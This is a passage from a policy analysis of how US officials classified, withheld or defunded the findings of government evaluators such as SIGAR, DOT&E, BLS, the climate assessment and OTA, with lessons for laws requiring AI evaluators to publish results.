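| Monthly losses of soldiers and police through attrition | October 2013 | NATO Secret |
| Each force's size as a share of its target | 2010 to 2014, depending on the force | Mostly NATO Confidential |
| Exact size and exact target of each force | 2009 to 2014, depending on the force | Mostly NATO Confidential |
| Share of army and police equipment ready for use | April 2016 (army), April 2017 (police) | NATO Secret |
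| Assessments of the forces and their ministries | 2009 (forces), 2012 (ministries) | NATO Secret |

Seven of the 33 figures were already classified when SIGAR received them on 21 September. The other 26 arrived unclassified, and the command classified them on 15 October, about two weeks before SIGAR published its report. For everything except casualties, the command cited a new interpretation of the NATO mission's classification guide, but it did not say what had prompted the change. Officials had classified nearly all of the same data in January 2015 but soon relented.

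Some of the restrictions were precise. SIGAR could still publish each force's approximate size, but it could publish a force's exact target only if it left out the actual size. Readers could learn roughly how big the army was, or how big it should have been, but not how far it fell short. Officials could restrict an AI evaluator in the same way by letting it publish either a threshold or a rough account of a model's results, but never both.

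The evidence that the US command classified figures in October 2017 to avoid embarrassment is mixed. The Afghan government had asked for secrecy on casualties, according to WFDD's *US military withholds key measures Afghan war*, and an army at war has reason to hide its losses. The command also left public perhaps the most embarrassing number in the report. VOA (2017) reported that, as of August 2017, Kabul controlled or influenced only 56.8 per cent of the country's 407 districts, the lowest share in two years. Officials who only wanted to hide bad news would have classified that figure first. But some of the newly secret figures had been public for eight years, and the command gave no example of harm from their publication.

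In January 2018 officials did tell SIGAR not to publish the district figures, although the figures were unclassified and nobody gave a reason, according to Stars and Stripes' *Watchdog*. SIGAR put them in an annex that the public could not see. This was the first time anyone had told it to withhold unclassified information from a quarterly report. The Pentagon blamed human error, according to the BloombergQuint headline *Pentagon Says Human Error Muzzled Afghanistan Watchdog's Report*, and SIGAR later published the figures. Kabul's share of districts had fallen again, to 55.8 per cent. The later release is consistent with either an honest mistake or a retreat under criticism.

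The district figures lasted one more year. In spring 2019 Resolute Support told SIGAR that it had stopped assessing who controlled each district, because the assessments were "of limited decision-making value" to its commander. It also cited uncertainty in the models behind them, according to the Afghan Studies Center (2019). In the last assessment, for October 2018, the Afghan government held 54 per cent of districts, down from 72 per cent in November 2015, according to KUOW's *The U.S. public will no longer have a key data point*. The mission also discontinued a tracker of the Afghan forces' reforms that quarter, according to USAID OIG (2019), a report from the inspectors general who oversaw the mission.

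SIGAR said the district data were the mission's only unclassified measure that had consistently tracked security on the ground. It is natural to suspect that the mission stopped supplying them to avoid embarrassment, and it did not explain why a commander would have little use for knowing who held which district. But the mission had already supplied falling figures for about three years, and the government's share had dropped by less than two points in the final year. General Scott Miller, the commander, may have preferred other information. The United States was also negotiating with the Taliban at the time, and a published record of lost territory would not have helped it.

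Ending the assessments was a form of narrowing, and it deprived the public and Congress of more information than classification had. While the command classified its figures, SIGAR could still give them to cleared legislators in an annex. Once the mission stopped making the assessments, SIGAR had no figures to give. Resolute Support told SIGAR that no other product gave the command district-level data, so even a legislator with every clearance could not have obtained the figures. John Sopko, who led SIGAR, complained in Marine Corps Times' *Classified or nonexistent* that Afghans, the Taliban and the US military all knew who controlled each district, and only American taxpayers did not.

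Congress recovered very little of the restricted information. Sopko testified before a House committee on 1 November 2017, soon after the first restrictions became public, and put SIGAR's table into the record. Dawn's *Afghan govt losing control over its territory* reported that the command nevertheless restricted data on casualties and attrition, and most assessments, again in the next quarter.

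### The Pentagon's weapons testers

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983, after the military had sent troops weapons that failed in combat. The office oversees tests of new weapons in realistic conditions and reports on whether they work. Unlike CAISI, it has its own statute, a Senate-confirmed director and a legal duty to report every year. It sometimes embarrasses leading domestic companies, such as the maker of the F-35 fighter.

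Congress has repeatedly rewritten the duty to report. The amendments listed under the U.S. Code's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* include these changes.

| Year of the law | What Congress changed |
|---|---|
| 1994 | Any classified annual report must come with an unclassified version |
| 2016 | The report is due by 31 January each year, and the duty ends in 2021 |
| 2019 | The duty ends in 2025 |
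| January 2021 | The duty ends in 2026 |
| December 2021 | The end date disappears |
| 2022 | The public version must be free of safeguarding and dissemination controls |

The end date is less clear than the table shows. Another section of the 2016 law ended the requirement for many reports to Congress on 31 December 2021, and a note in the Code still lists DOT&E's report among them. Congress had removed the end date from DOT&E's own statute four days before that date. A Pentagon lawyer could cite the note as grounds for dropping the report. But Congress changed the rules for the report in 2022 and ordered DOT&E to add new topics to it in December 2025, so it clearly considers the duty still in force.

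In December 2021 the office's acting head, Raymond O'Toole, announced that the next report would have two editions, one for the public and one for Congress and the Pentagon. The second would contain "controlled unclassified information", which is not secret but which officials may not release freely. O'Toole said the details "shouldn't wind up in our adversaries' hands", according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon tester to restrict info on weapons programs, raising transparency concerns* (2021). The law at the time required an unclassified version only if a report was classified, so the office could use this lesser category to restrict details without triggering the requirement.

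The Pentagon released the public edition on 27 January 2022. Legislators received the full detail in a restricted edition, which the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, also obtained. Senator Elizabeth Warren and others protested that the office had stopped publishing details of failures in the F-35 and other weapons. In December 2022 Congress required a version free of dissemination controls. According to Breaking Defense (2023), the next report, in January 2023, had no restricted edition and again described the problems of major weapons in depth.

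Congress won more in this case than in the other two, and it won quickly. The evidence about motive is thin. O'Toole gave a coherent security reason, and no scandal preceded his decision. But the restricted edition hid shortcomings that the office had described publicly for years, so a desire to spare the military's weapons programmes bad publicity may well have contributed.

### Fewer testers, then no public reports

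On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) justified the cuts by citing an internal review that had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons. It projected savings of more than $300 million a year. It also ended contractor support within seven days and put the office's senior executives on leave.

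The size of the cut depends on the starting count. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) counted 94 staff, 82 of them civilians. Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) gave 126 authorised civilian positions. A breakdown by unit in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by Congress's auditor, GAO, adds up to 89 positions before the cut, 30 just after it and 45 by January 2026. On any of these counts, the office initially lost more than half its civilian posts and later regained some.

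The office's list of weapons programmes to oversee fell from 265 to 173 in a year, after staying between 237 and 266 since 2021. The cut in staff cannot explain the whole drop, because some programmes had finished testing and officials had cancelled or merged others. But the remaining staff told GAO that they each had more programmes than before, or had programmes outside their expertise, and that the military might now receive weapons with undocumented faults. GAO did not identify a weapon that had reached troops with a fault the office had missed.

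There is little direct evidence that Hegseth cut the office because of its findings. His memo does not mention them, and he was cutting and reorganising much of the department, citing speed as the reason. But by May 2026, about a year after the cuts, the department had not given Congress a required analysis of their effects. Whatever the motive, the law on reporting did not prevent the cuts. A duty to publish an annual report does not specify how many weapons the report must cover, so a smaller office can publish less and still comply fully.

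Congress tried to fix this in December 2025. It required the department's budget request to be large enough for the office to do its job. Until September 2027, it also barred the Secretary from shrinking seven of the office's testing programmes without first sending Congress a plan and waiting 30 days. The annual report now had to assess part of the missile defence of the US homeland. The office submitted its next report on 13 March 2026, about six weeks late, and published it.

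On 30 July 2026 the office's director, Amy Henninger, restricted access to 25 years of annual reports. Readers now need a military access card, which officials issue only after an FBI background check, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). The Pentagon said adversaries could use AI to combine scattered unclassified facts into detailed profiles of American weaknesses. At Henninger's 2025 nomination hearing, Warren asked her to make sure the reports informed the public as much as possible, and Henninger promised to do so "to the maximum extent possible".

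This argument deserves some weight, because facts that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. The rule about Afghan forces' sizes and targets rested on the same logic, and AI has made combining such facts easier. But the argument has no obvious limit. It could apply to nearly anything a government publishes, including an evaluator's reassuring findings about AI models. It also fits badly with how the office removed the reports. The office took down the links but left the files on the same website, where POGO could still open them on 17 August. POGO then posted its own copies, and adversaries who wanted the old reports presumably had them already.

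The removal also doesn't look like an attempt to hide one failure, because it covers 25 years of reports under presidents of both parties. Critics see a broader motive. In Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026), Gabe Murphy of Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that campaigns against wasteful spending, said that parts of Golden Dome, the president's planned missile shield, would perform badly in real tests. The next report would have to cover homeland missile defence. Earlier in 2026, for the first time in more than 20 years, other defence officials had also stopped GAO from publishing its annual review of the F-35, by labelling it controlled unclassified information. The two actions together are better evidence of an aversion to bad publicity than the removal alone, but they don't show why Henninger acted.

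The removal appears to break two laws. One is the 2022 amendment, and the other, which POGO identified, requires the Pentagon to post on a public website any report it must by law send to Congress. On 12 August Warren and Representative Donald Norcross sent Hegseth a letter with 26 questions, asking when the office would restore the reports and requesting answers within two weeks (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). At the end of the month Defense News reported that legislators were still demanding answers. Because POGO kept copies, the public lost little of what the office had already written, but it stands to lose more when the next report comes due on 31 January 2027.

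### What the annexes held

| Case | Stated reason | What legislators still received | What the public got back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship inspections, 2008 | Security | A guaranteed yearly report only from 2018 | Fleet-wide summaries, after about ten years |
| Afghan force data, 2017 | Afghan request; new reading of the classification guide | Restricted figures in an annex | Rough totals |
| Afghan district control, 2018–19 | First human error, then little value to the commander | An annex in 2018, then nothing | The blocked figures, for about a year |
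| Weapons reports, 2022 | Keeping details from adversaries | The full restricted edition | Full reports from January 2023 |
| Weapons reports, 2026 | Adversaries' use of AI | Full reports, under the same law | Nothing by the end of August |

In the numerical example earlier, a government classified a bad finding when secrecy would harm it less than publication. The Navy seems to have suffered little from ten years of secrecy, because the reports covered individual ships and reached the press only when someone asked for them. The restricted edition of the weapons report did the government more harm, because the public expected the report every January, POGO obtained the missing details, and a senator could object to something specific. Regular publication probably makes later secrecy more harmful to the government, though the removal of 2026 shows that this does not always prevent it.

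An annex can also hold unclassified material, such as the district figures in SIGAR's 2018 annex. The F-35 details in the restricted edition of 2022 were also unclassified. A publication duty for AI evaluators that exempts only classified material would leave the same gap that Congress had to close for DOT&E, because officials could choose a lesser label. The 2022 wording, which rules out any control on dissemination, is a better model. Officials might then classify the material instead, but that usually takes a formal justification.

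Classified annexes kept legislators reasonably well informed while someone was still producing the findings. They were no use after the Afghan assessments ended, and they would not show what a testing office that had been cut back had failed to examine. Legislators who accept an annex as a compromise should therefore specify the measures it must contain, so that officials cannot leave it empty by ceasing to collect them.

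### Declaring what officials withheld

SIGAR's table from October 2017 is the best example of how to document such changes. For each figure, it gives the new level of secrecy, the official reason, the date of the change and how long the figure had been public. The table disclosed none of the restricted numbers, yet it showed reporters and legislators that one vague reason covered 32 of the 33 entries. A law could require the same from an AI evaluator, and it would be hard to object on security grounds. An entry might state that officials classified a cyberattack score on 15 October, after the evaluator had recorded it as unclassified.

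No law seems to have required SIGAR to produce its table. SIGAR was independent of the command whose restrictions it described, and Sopko was willing to annoy the Pentagon. CAISI's staff work for the department that would withhold the findings, so a duty to declare what was withheld would need someone outside the department to compile or check the list.

If officials classify only bad findings, readers can guess at those findings from a list of withheld items, as with the annexes in the numerical example, so officials will resist making the list. Congress could avoid this by requiring evaluators to decide before a test which of its results will go into the annex, whatever they are. This rule would also have stopped the command from restricting 26 figures that it had already supplied as unclassified. Officials would still need a way to protect a result that is more dangerous than expected,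 but Congress could require them to justify that exception to legislators within a few days.

The list should include measures that officials have discontinued as well as those they have classified. SIGAR learned that the district assessments had ended because it asked for them every quarter and the command had to reply. If an AI evaluator ran the same cyber test on every leading model, people would likewise expect a result for each one, and a missing result would need an explanation. The evaluator could drop a test without anybody noticing if it chose new ones each time.

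## Evaluators dismissed, defunded or restricted after publishing

The US military mostly responded to unwelcome reports by restricting who could read them. In four civilian cases, a president or Congress instead acted against the people who produced the findings. Each case raises the questions of whether outsiders could still read the findings afterwards and whether the evaluator could still produce new findings.

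### The jobs report of August 2025

On 1 August 2025 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that employers had added only 73,000 jobs in July. It also cut its earlier figures for May and June by a combined 258,000, the largest such revision since early in the Covid-19 crisis, according to Wealth Professional's *Trump says the jobs data was “rigged”*. President Trump dismissed the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, within hours. He called the report "rigged" to make him look bad but gave no evidence, according to *Trump fires labor data chief over disappointing jobs report* (Camino Gonzalez, 2025).

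The motive in the military cases is mostly guesswork, but here the president stated his own. He may sincerely have believed that an unusually large revision meant bad work. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Fires Labor Statistics Head, Prompting Concerns About Data* (2025) reported that economists who had served under both parties quickly defended McEntarfer and the bureau, but their support did not save her job.

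McEntarfer did not choose when to publish the jobs report. It is one of 36 statistics that the government treats as principal economic indicators, and a directive from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) governs their release. In 1971 critics attacked the Nixon administration for how it publicly described some of the bureau's unemployment figures. Congress responded with monthly hearings on the unemployment rate, and OMB responded with the directive, according to the Federal Register (2008).

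Each agency gives the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) its release dates for the following year, and OMB publishes them together. OMB issued the *Schedule of Release Dates for Principal Federal Economic Indicators for 2025* (2024) in September 2024, when Joe Biden was president. Under OMB's directive, agencies should release monthly and quarterly figures within 22 working days of the end of the period they cover. One reason OMB gives is that a short gap between finishing the figures and releasing them leaves less time for leaks. A short gap also leaves less time for an official to pressure the people who compile them.

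To hold back the July figures, officials would therefore have had to miss a date that banks and newspapers were waiting for. Brookings' *Principal Federal Economic Indicators (PFEIs)* describes the fixed dates as a protection against political interference, and in this case they worked. The figures stayed public, and William Wiatrowski, a longtime BLS official, became acting head, according to Axios' *Trump fires labor statistics chief after weak jobs report* (2025). The next report was worse, with only 22,000 new jobs in August, according to *Trump Fired BLS Chief Over ‘Rigged’ Jobs Report* (2025) on The Space Coast Rocket, a local news site. On 26 September 2025 OMB published the release dates for 2026 as usual.

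One bad jobs report a month after a dismissal is limited evidence that the staff felt no pressure. Many people compile the jobs figures by a settled method, so a new head would need time to change them. An AI evaluator has far fewer staff and relies more on judgement, so losing its head could affect its findings sooner.

A legislature could still copy the calendar by setting four dates a year on which an evaluator must publish the results of every test it finished at least 22 working days earlier. The dates should also apply to corrections, because Trump objected to the revision as well as the new figure. An evaluator that rescored a model after finding a flaw in its test could face the same accusation, but would have a better defence if it always published corrections on a set day.

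### The climate report that a court ordered

The National Climate Assessment, the US government's main report on how climate change affects the country, also has a deadline, but a much looser one. The Global Change Research Act of 1990 requires an assessment at least every four years. The government submitted one in November 2000 but missed the next deadline, in November 2004. Three environmental groups sued two years later.

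The government argued that the act let it decide when to report, and that only Congress could complain if it was late. In *Center for Biological Diversity v. Brennan* (2007), Judge Saundra Brown Armstrong of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected the timing argument because the act set plain deadlines and gave officials no discretion over them. She ordered the government to produce the assessment by 31 May 2008. It did so on 29 May, about three and a half years late. The Center for Biological Diversity, the lead plaintiff, credited the lawsuit for the release.

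Whether the groups could sue was a much closer question. The act requires the government only to submit the assessment "to the President and the Congress", so Armstrong found that the public had no legal right to the information in it. The climate programme's guidelines promised public drafts and public comment, but she could not enforce them because they did not have the force of law. The groups still won this point because the act also requires a research plan, on which the public may comment, and the research done under that plan feeds into the assessment. By failing to produce the plan, the government had denied the groups their chance to influence both documents.

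Two legislators, Senator John Kerry and Representative Jay Inslee, asked to join the suit, arguing that the government owed them the report. Armstrong refused because, under the act, the government owed it to Congress as a whole, not to individual members. She pointed out that they could hold hearings, issue subpoenas, use the budget or change the law.

If a law told an AI evaluator to report only to Congress, a court might find that neither the public nor individual legislators had a right to sue over a missing report. Congress could still act as a body, but the president's party might hold the majority. Armstrong suggested two amendments that would have made the climate case simpler, one allowing citizens to sue and one stating that the public is entitled to the report. An AI law could include both.

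Her ruling also had limits. She distinguished a missing report from a poor one, since earlier courts had refused to judge whether a report to Congress was good enough. She also left open whether the government could submit 21 separate papers instead of one assessment, as it planned, because the act does not specify the form. A government could use either limit to comply while saying little.

### The day after Thanksgiving

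The first Trump administration published the fourth assessment in November 2018, the day after Thanksgiving, when many Americans are travelling or shopping. Idaho Learning News' *Fired by President Trump, 175 Climate Scientists Published the Report Anyway* (2026), which misdates the release to 2017, says many people saw the timing as an attempt to bury the findings. The administration withheld nothing, so a court would have had no reason to intervene. But the Act sets only a maximum interval between reports, so officials can pick the quietest day within it, whereas the jobs figures come out on a fixed day.

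### Dismissed authors and a missing website

In April 2025 the second Trump administration cancelled the contract that supported the sixth National Climate Assessment. On 28 April it emailed the roughly 400 authors that it was reconsidering the report's scope and "releasing all current assessment participants from their roles", according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Authors for Forthcoming Sixth National Climate Assessment Disbanded by Trump Administration*. About three months later the programme's website, the main public source of all the earlier assessments, went offline (Pacenza, Stoll and Chernila, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Amend National Climate Study*).

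The people writing the sixth assessment lost their roles before they published it, so the government was not punishing them for its conclusions and was more likely reacting to the earlier editions. In July 2026 a White House spokesperson told S&P Global (2026) that the programme had served "political agendas instead of sound science".

Nobody could yet use the 2007 ruling to get the report back, because it concerned a report that was already late. The government published the fifth assessment on 14 November 2023, so the sixth is not overdue until November 2027. Plaintiffs might persuade a judge to act sooner. If a suit filed then took about 18 months to force a release, as the earlier one did, the sixth assessment would appear around May 2029, after the president's term ends. It could well take longer, because officials were already preparing their reports in 2007, whereas work on the sixth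 was still at a standstill in July 2026.

In July 2026 the White House revived the climate programme and put it under Matthew Wielicki, a geologist who has questioned mainstream climate science. Judith Curry, a climate scientist, had told E&E News that she expected five people from an Energy Department panel to work on the next assessment. She was on that panel, which wrote a disputed climate report in 2025. On 30 January 2026 a federal judge ruled that the department had broken the law on advisory committees in running the panel, and ordered it to release the panel's documents, according to *What a Recent Court Win Reveals About the Trump Administration’s Unlawful Attacks*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists, one of the plaintiffs. The court could make officials disclose how they had set up the panel, but it did not decide who should write the next assessment.

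On 25 August 2026, almost three years after the fifth assessment was published, the revived programme proposed amending it to label its highest-emission scenarios implausible and say that they "should not be used in authoritative federal work products". According to the Los Angeles Times' *The Trump administration wants to revise the latest National Climate Assessment* (2026), scientists already accept that this high-emission future has become implausible and plan to drop it from the next international climate report. In *Comment on proposed amendment to the Fifth National Climate Assessment* (2026), Kopp, a climate scientist at Rutgers University, agreed that such scenarios are not the expected path, but he wanted the government to withdraw the amendment and address the question in the sixth assessment, through peer review. Pacenza and colleagues noted that the proposal adds no similar caveat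 to the most optimistic scenario. The comment period closed on 9 September, and the White House had not said when it would decide.

AI findings could be treated the same way. If an evaluator tested a model without its safeguards, a government could leave the finding online but add a note saying that the test conditions were unrealistic and that agencies should ignore the finding. The note might be partly right. A law could require any later amendment to be published as a separate, dated document, signed by whoever wrote it, next to the unaltered original.

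An independent copy of the full *Fifth National Climate Assessment* (2023) remains available. Outsiders have also continued some of the work. By October 2026 a team of 175 scientists, many of them veterans of earlier assessments, had published their own findings in two peer-reviewed journals, according to an Idaho Learning News summary of an NBC News report. Their articles have no official standing, so no agency has to take them into account.

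### The office that Congress closed

In 1995 Congress closed one of its own evaluators, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which it had created in 1972 to advise its committees on science and technology. OTA was overseen by a board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties. Committees requested the reports, but OTA delivered them to Congress and the public at the same time, according to The Scientist, a magazine that counted nearly 800 of them.

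In March 1995 the Office of Technology Assessment had 190 employees and a budget of $21.97 million, according to the American Institute of Physics bulletin *On the Edge* (1995). Senator Connie Mack, the Florida Republican who chaired the subcommittee responsible for Congress's own budget, planned to end the office's funding, and Congress had done so by the autumn.

The budget explanation is plausible even though OTA took less than 1 per cent of the $2.4 billion that Congress spent on itself and its agencies. AIP's *Pessimistic Outlook for Office of Technology Assessment* (1995) reported that Senate leaders wanted to cut that total by $200 million in the next fiscal year, and closing OTA would supply about 11 per cent of the cut. It would also show that Congress was willing to cut its own spending first. The closure was part of the balanced-budget drive of Newt Gingrich, the Republican Speaker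 of the House, according to the Center for Study of Responsive Law, an advocacy group that wants OTA back.

The partisan explanation also has some support, since Republicans led the effort to close OTA and some members suspected it of bias. But the split was not strictly partisan. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, lists the Republican senators Chuck Grassley and Ted Stevens among OTA's strong supporters and the Democrat Harry Reid among its strong critics, and notes that several votes were close. It considers short-term political symbolism by far the main reason for the closure.

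That is probably right about the timing. The suspicion of bias may help explain why Congress chose OTA over some other small office, because an agency with few passionate defenders is easy to cut as a symbolic gesture. These accounts do not trace the closure to any one report, so OTA's case is weaker evidence of retaliation than McEntarfer's. It is better evidence that a legislature can lose interest in its own evaluator, and a yearly budget vote makes the evaluator easy to defund when that happens.

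OTA's reports are still easy to find in a comprehensive archive kept by the Federation of American Scientists (2010), a nonprofit group, which was still online in August 2026. But the assessment work largely stopped for years. GAO, Congress's auditor, took up technology assessments in 2002 and had produced 16 by 2019, less than one a year, according to Sargent (2020), in *The Office of Technology Assessment*. OTA had averaged about 35 reports a year, though the two counts may not cover the same kinds of document. In 2019, at Congress's direction, GAO set up a dedicated science office and planned to expand it from 49 analysts to 140.

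### Gun research after 1996

Congress can also narrow research without closing an agency. By the early 1990s public health researchers were reporting that a gun in the home raises the risk of homicide. The National Rifle Association, the main American gun lobby, accused them of bias and pressed Congress to cut the gun research budget of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), according to WABE's *After Two Decades, Congress To Resume Gun Violence Research Funding*. In 1996 Representative Jay Dickey of Arkansas added a sentence to a spending bill that barred the CDC from using its injury-prevention money to "advocate or promote gun control".

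Read literally, the sentence left the CDC free to study guns. But Congress also cut $2.6 million from the agency's budget, exactly the amount set aside for gun violence research (The Verge, 2018, citing the journal Science; reproduced by The Verge Today). CDC leaders took the matching sum as a sign of what Congress wanted and largely stopped the work, fearing for the rest of their funding, according to The Trace (2019), a news site that covers guns. NIST's managers seem to have made a similar guess when they held back their red-teaming study.

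According to a gun researcher writing for BioMed Central, a scientific publisher, funding for firearm injury prevention fell 96 per cent over the next 15 years, and peer-reviewed publications on gun violence fell more than 60 per cent. Other causes may have contributed to the decline, and the researcher had an interest in restoring the money. But a cut that size would have driven people out of the field. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health quoted David Hemenway, a Harvard professor of health policy, as saying he had never advised doctoral students to become gun researchers "because they couldn't make a living".

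The restriction was hard to undo. President Obama ordered the CDC to study gun violence in 2013, but Congress provided no money for it. In 2018 Congress clarified that the 1996 wording did not forbid research, but CDC leaders still said they needed dedicated funds, according to The Hill's *Congress reaches deal to fund gun violence research*. Congress agreed on $25 million for 2020, half of what Democrats had sought, split equally between the CDC and the National Institutes of Health, and left the 1996 wording in place. If Congress had kept spending $2.6 million a year from 1997 to 2019, it would have spent about $60 million.

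Dickey himself later regretted the result. He told NPR in 2015 that researchers would have found a solution by then, according to AJMC, a journal of managed care.

A duty to publish would have changed nothing, because the published studies stayed in the journals throughout. A legislature that disliked an AI finding could restrict the evaluator in the same way, for example by forbidding it to "promote the regulation" of AI models and removing the budget for its cyberattack tests. The evaluator's managers might then avoid any finding that could be read as an argument for regulation. A vague ban is hard to challenge in court because the agency enforces it on itself.

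### Which protections held

| Case | Published findings | People who produced them | Later findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs figures, 2025 | Stayed public | President dismissed the head; staff continued | Next report came out |
| Climate assessment, 2025–26 | Official site gone; outside copy remains | Government dismissed about 400 authors | Official work halted; outsiders published some |
| Technology office, 1995 | Outside archive | Congress closed the office | Little for years, then a substitute |
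| Gun research, 1996 | Stayed in journals | CDC lost its gun research budget | Sharp fall for over 20 years |

Copies held elsewhere were the most reliable protection for findings that evaluators had already published. They are cheap to make, and officials cannot easily remove them. Copying works best before a dispute starts, so a law could require evaluators to deposit each report with several libraries on the day of release.

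Release dates set to the exact day protected the jobs figures. The climate law gave the government four years for each report, so it could publish one at Thanksgiving, and it could stop work in 2025 without yet missing a deadline. Courts could force the government to publish a report that was wholly missing, though slowly. They are much less useful against a budget cut, since Congress decides what to fund.

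McEntarfer had a good professional reputation, OTA had a board balanced between the parties, and the climate authors were working on a report required by law, but none of these protections kept the evaluators in post. The law did not specify who should write the climate assessment, so officials could dismiss one set of authors and look for another.

The dismissed climate scientists could keep working because much of the evidence about the climate is public, but a dismissed AI evaluator loses access to unreleased models. Volunteers could not repeat the tests without the developer's consent. The nearest substitute would be an outside body with its own agreements with developers, or a foreign institute such as UK AISI.

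These four cases were included because something went wrong, so they are weak evidence of how often publication ends badly. The same is true of the Pentagon testing office that lost most of its civilian posts and the inspectors general whom presidents have dismissed. Such a list leaves out uneventful releases, which are common among the 36 economic indicators. Even if agencies released each indicator only four times a year, that would make 144 releases annually, and nearly all of them pass without anyone losing a job. Most of those figures, however, pose little threat to anyone. A more useful measure would be the share of seriously unwelcome findings that led to a dismissal or a cut, but nobody seems to have counted those. A count would also miss cases in which a president considered a dismissal but decided that the headlines would be too damaging.

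## Inspectors general and direct reports to legislatures

In the US, inspectors general, who work inside departments, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, which works outside them, have the job of telling Congress what a department might prefer it not to know. Either could, in principle, tell legislators that officials were withholding an AI evaluator's finding.

### How an inspector general reports

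Congress created inspectors general in 1978, after the Watergate scandal. The Inspector General Act, as reproduced by the DoD Office of Inspector General, requires each one to keep both the agency head and Congress "fully and currently informed" of fraud and other serious problems.

The U.S. Code's *Government Organization and Employees* requires inspectors general to make a routine report to Congress every six months. The report covers serious problems in the agency and recommendations that the agency has not carried out. It must also describe any attempt to interfere with the inspector general's independence, for example by restricting the office's budget or delaying access to information. The inspector general has a month after each half-year ends to deliver the report to the agency head, who then has 30 days to send it to Congress and may attach comments. The agency head must make copies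 available to the public within another 60 days.

If officials shelved an AI finding on 1 October, the inspector general might not report it until 30 April, Congress might not receive the report until 30 May, and the public might not be able to get a copy until 29 July. The developer could have replaced the model by then. An inspector general can publish faster by recommending that the agency correct something, because the law requires the office to post such recommendations online within three days of sending the final version to the agency head.

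For "particularly serious or flagrant" problems there is a quicker route, often called the seven-day letter. The inspector general reports to the agency head immediately, and the head must forward the report to Congress within seven calendar days, again with any comments. The head has no legal power to stop it. Apart from a rule about tax returns, nothing in the Act permits anyone to withhold information from Congress, but the Act does not authorise an inspector general to publish classified material.

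The Commerce Department's inspector general could investigate a suppressed CAISI finding. But a seven-day letter has to concern a problem in how the department runs its programmes, which might include hiding evidence that a model is dangerous but not the danger itself. The inspector general would also have to learn of the suppression, most likely from a CAISI employee. If the instruction came from the White House, as it reportedly did in June 2026, some of the people who could explain it would work in an office with no inspector general of its own.

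A president can dismiss an inspector general but must by law notify Congress 30 days beforehand and give reasons. Both the reporting channel and this protection came under strain after 2019.

### The complaint of 2019

On 12 August 2019 an intelligence officer sent a complaint to Michael Atkinson, the inspector general for the intelligence agencies. The officer alleged that President Trump had used his office to seek foreign help in the 2020 election, mainly by pressing Ukraine's president in a phone call on 25 July to investigate Joe Biden.

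Under a separate law, the inspector general has 14 days to decide whether a complaint about an "urgent concern" appears credible. If it does, he sends it to the Director of National Intelligence, who has seven days to forward it to the congressional intelligence committees. Atkinson judged the complaint credible and sent it to the acting director, Joseph Maguire, on 26 August, so Congress should have received it by 2 September.

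Maguire consulted the White House and the Justice Department instead of forwarding the complaint. Justice Department lawyers advised on 3 September that it did not meet the law's definition of an urgent concern. They argued that the definition covered intelligence activities under the director's authority, and that a president's phone call with a foreign leader was not one.

On 9 September Atkinson wrote to the leaders of the House Intelligence Committee that he had received a complaint he considered credible and urgent, and that the director had not passed it on. He did not reveal what it alleged. The committee's chairman, Adam Schiff, issued a subpoena on 13 September and made the dispute public. Reporters uncovered much of the substance over the following week, and on 24 September the Senate unanimously called for the complaint's release to the committees. The committees received it the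 next day, 23 days late, and the public could read a lightly redacted copy on 26 September.

Atkinson's letter led to these events without disclosing a secret, because it gave a committee chairman something specific to demand. An AI law could give evaluators a similar right to tell legislators that a finding exists, how serious it is and who is holding it. This would help only if the legislators cared enough to act. Schiff was a Democrat in a House with a Democratic majority, and a chairman from the president's own party might have ignored the letter.

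The Justice Department's advice shows how officials can avoid any such duty by arguing that a matter falls outside the definition. If a law required a direct report only when a model crossed a pause threshold, officials could dispute whether it had, and the vague wording of most thresholds would help them. A duty to report every completed evaluation would leave less to argue about.

The House impeached Trump over Ukraine in December 2019, and the Senate acquitted him the following February. On 3 April 2020 Trump notified Congress that he was removing Atkinson because he no longer had the fullest confidence in him. Officials put Atkinson on leave immediately, so the 30 days' notice gave him no further time at work. The next day Trump told reporters that Atkinson had done a terrible job and criticised his handling of the complaint.

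Atkinson's dismissal is about as clear a case of retaliation as McEntarfer's, since in both the president explained what had annoyed him. But Atkinson lost his job six months after the complaint came out, so his dismissal could no longer affect what the public knew, though it could affect the next inspector general deciding whether to write such a letter. In 2022 Congress tightened the rules, requiring presidents to give detailed reasons specific to the person they were removing and restricting the use of leave during the notice period.

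### The dismissals of January 2025

Those stricter rules did not prevent a much larger removal. Trump dismissed at least 17 inspectors general soon after his second term began, according to the journalist Mike Spector. The Washington Examiner's *Federal judge declines to reinstate eight inspectors general fired by Trump* reported that the stated reason was unspecified "changing priorities". Greenblatt (2025), a former inspector general of the Interior Department, stressed in *District Court Ruling on Dismissal of IGs* that Congress had not received its 30 days' notice.

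Eight of the dismissed officials sued in February, seeking reinstatement and back pay. Justice Department lawyers replied that the law lets a president remove inspectors general "at any time and with no preconditions". They argued that the requirement to notify Congress is in a separate sentence and has no grammatical connection to the removal power, according to AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general fired by Trump*.

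On 24 September 2025, Judge Ana Reyes of the federal district court in Washington found it "obvious" that Trump had violated the Act, but she did not reinstate the plaintiffs because they had not shown irreparable harm. Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025) quotes her reasoning that an "inability to perform their duties for 30 days is not irreparable harm". She also said that Trump could dismiss them again if she reinstated them, The Washington Times (2025) reported.

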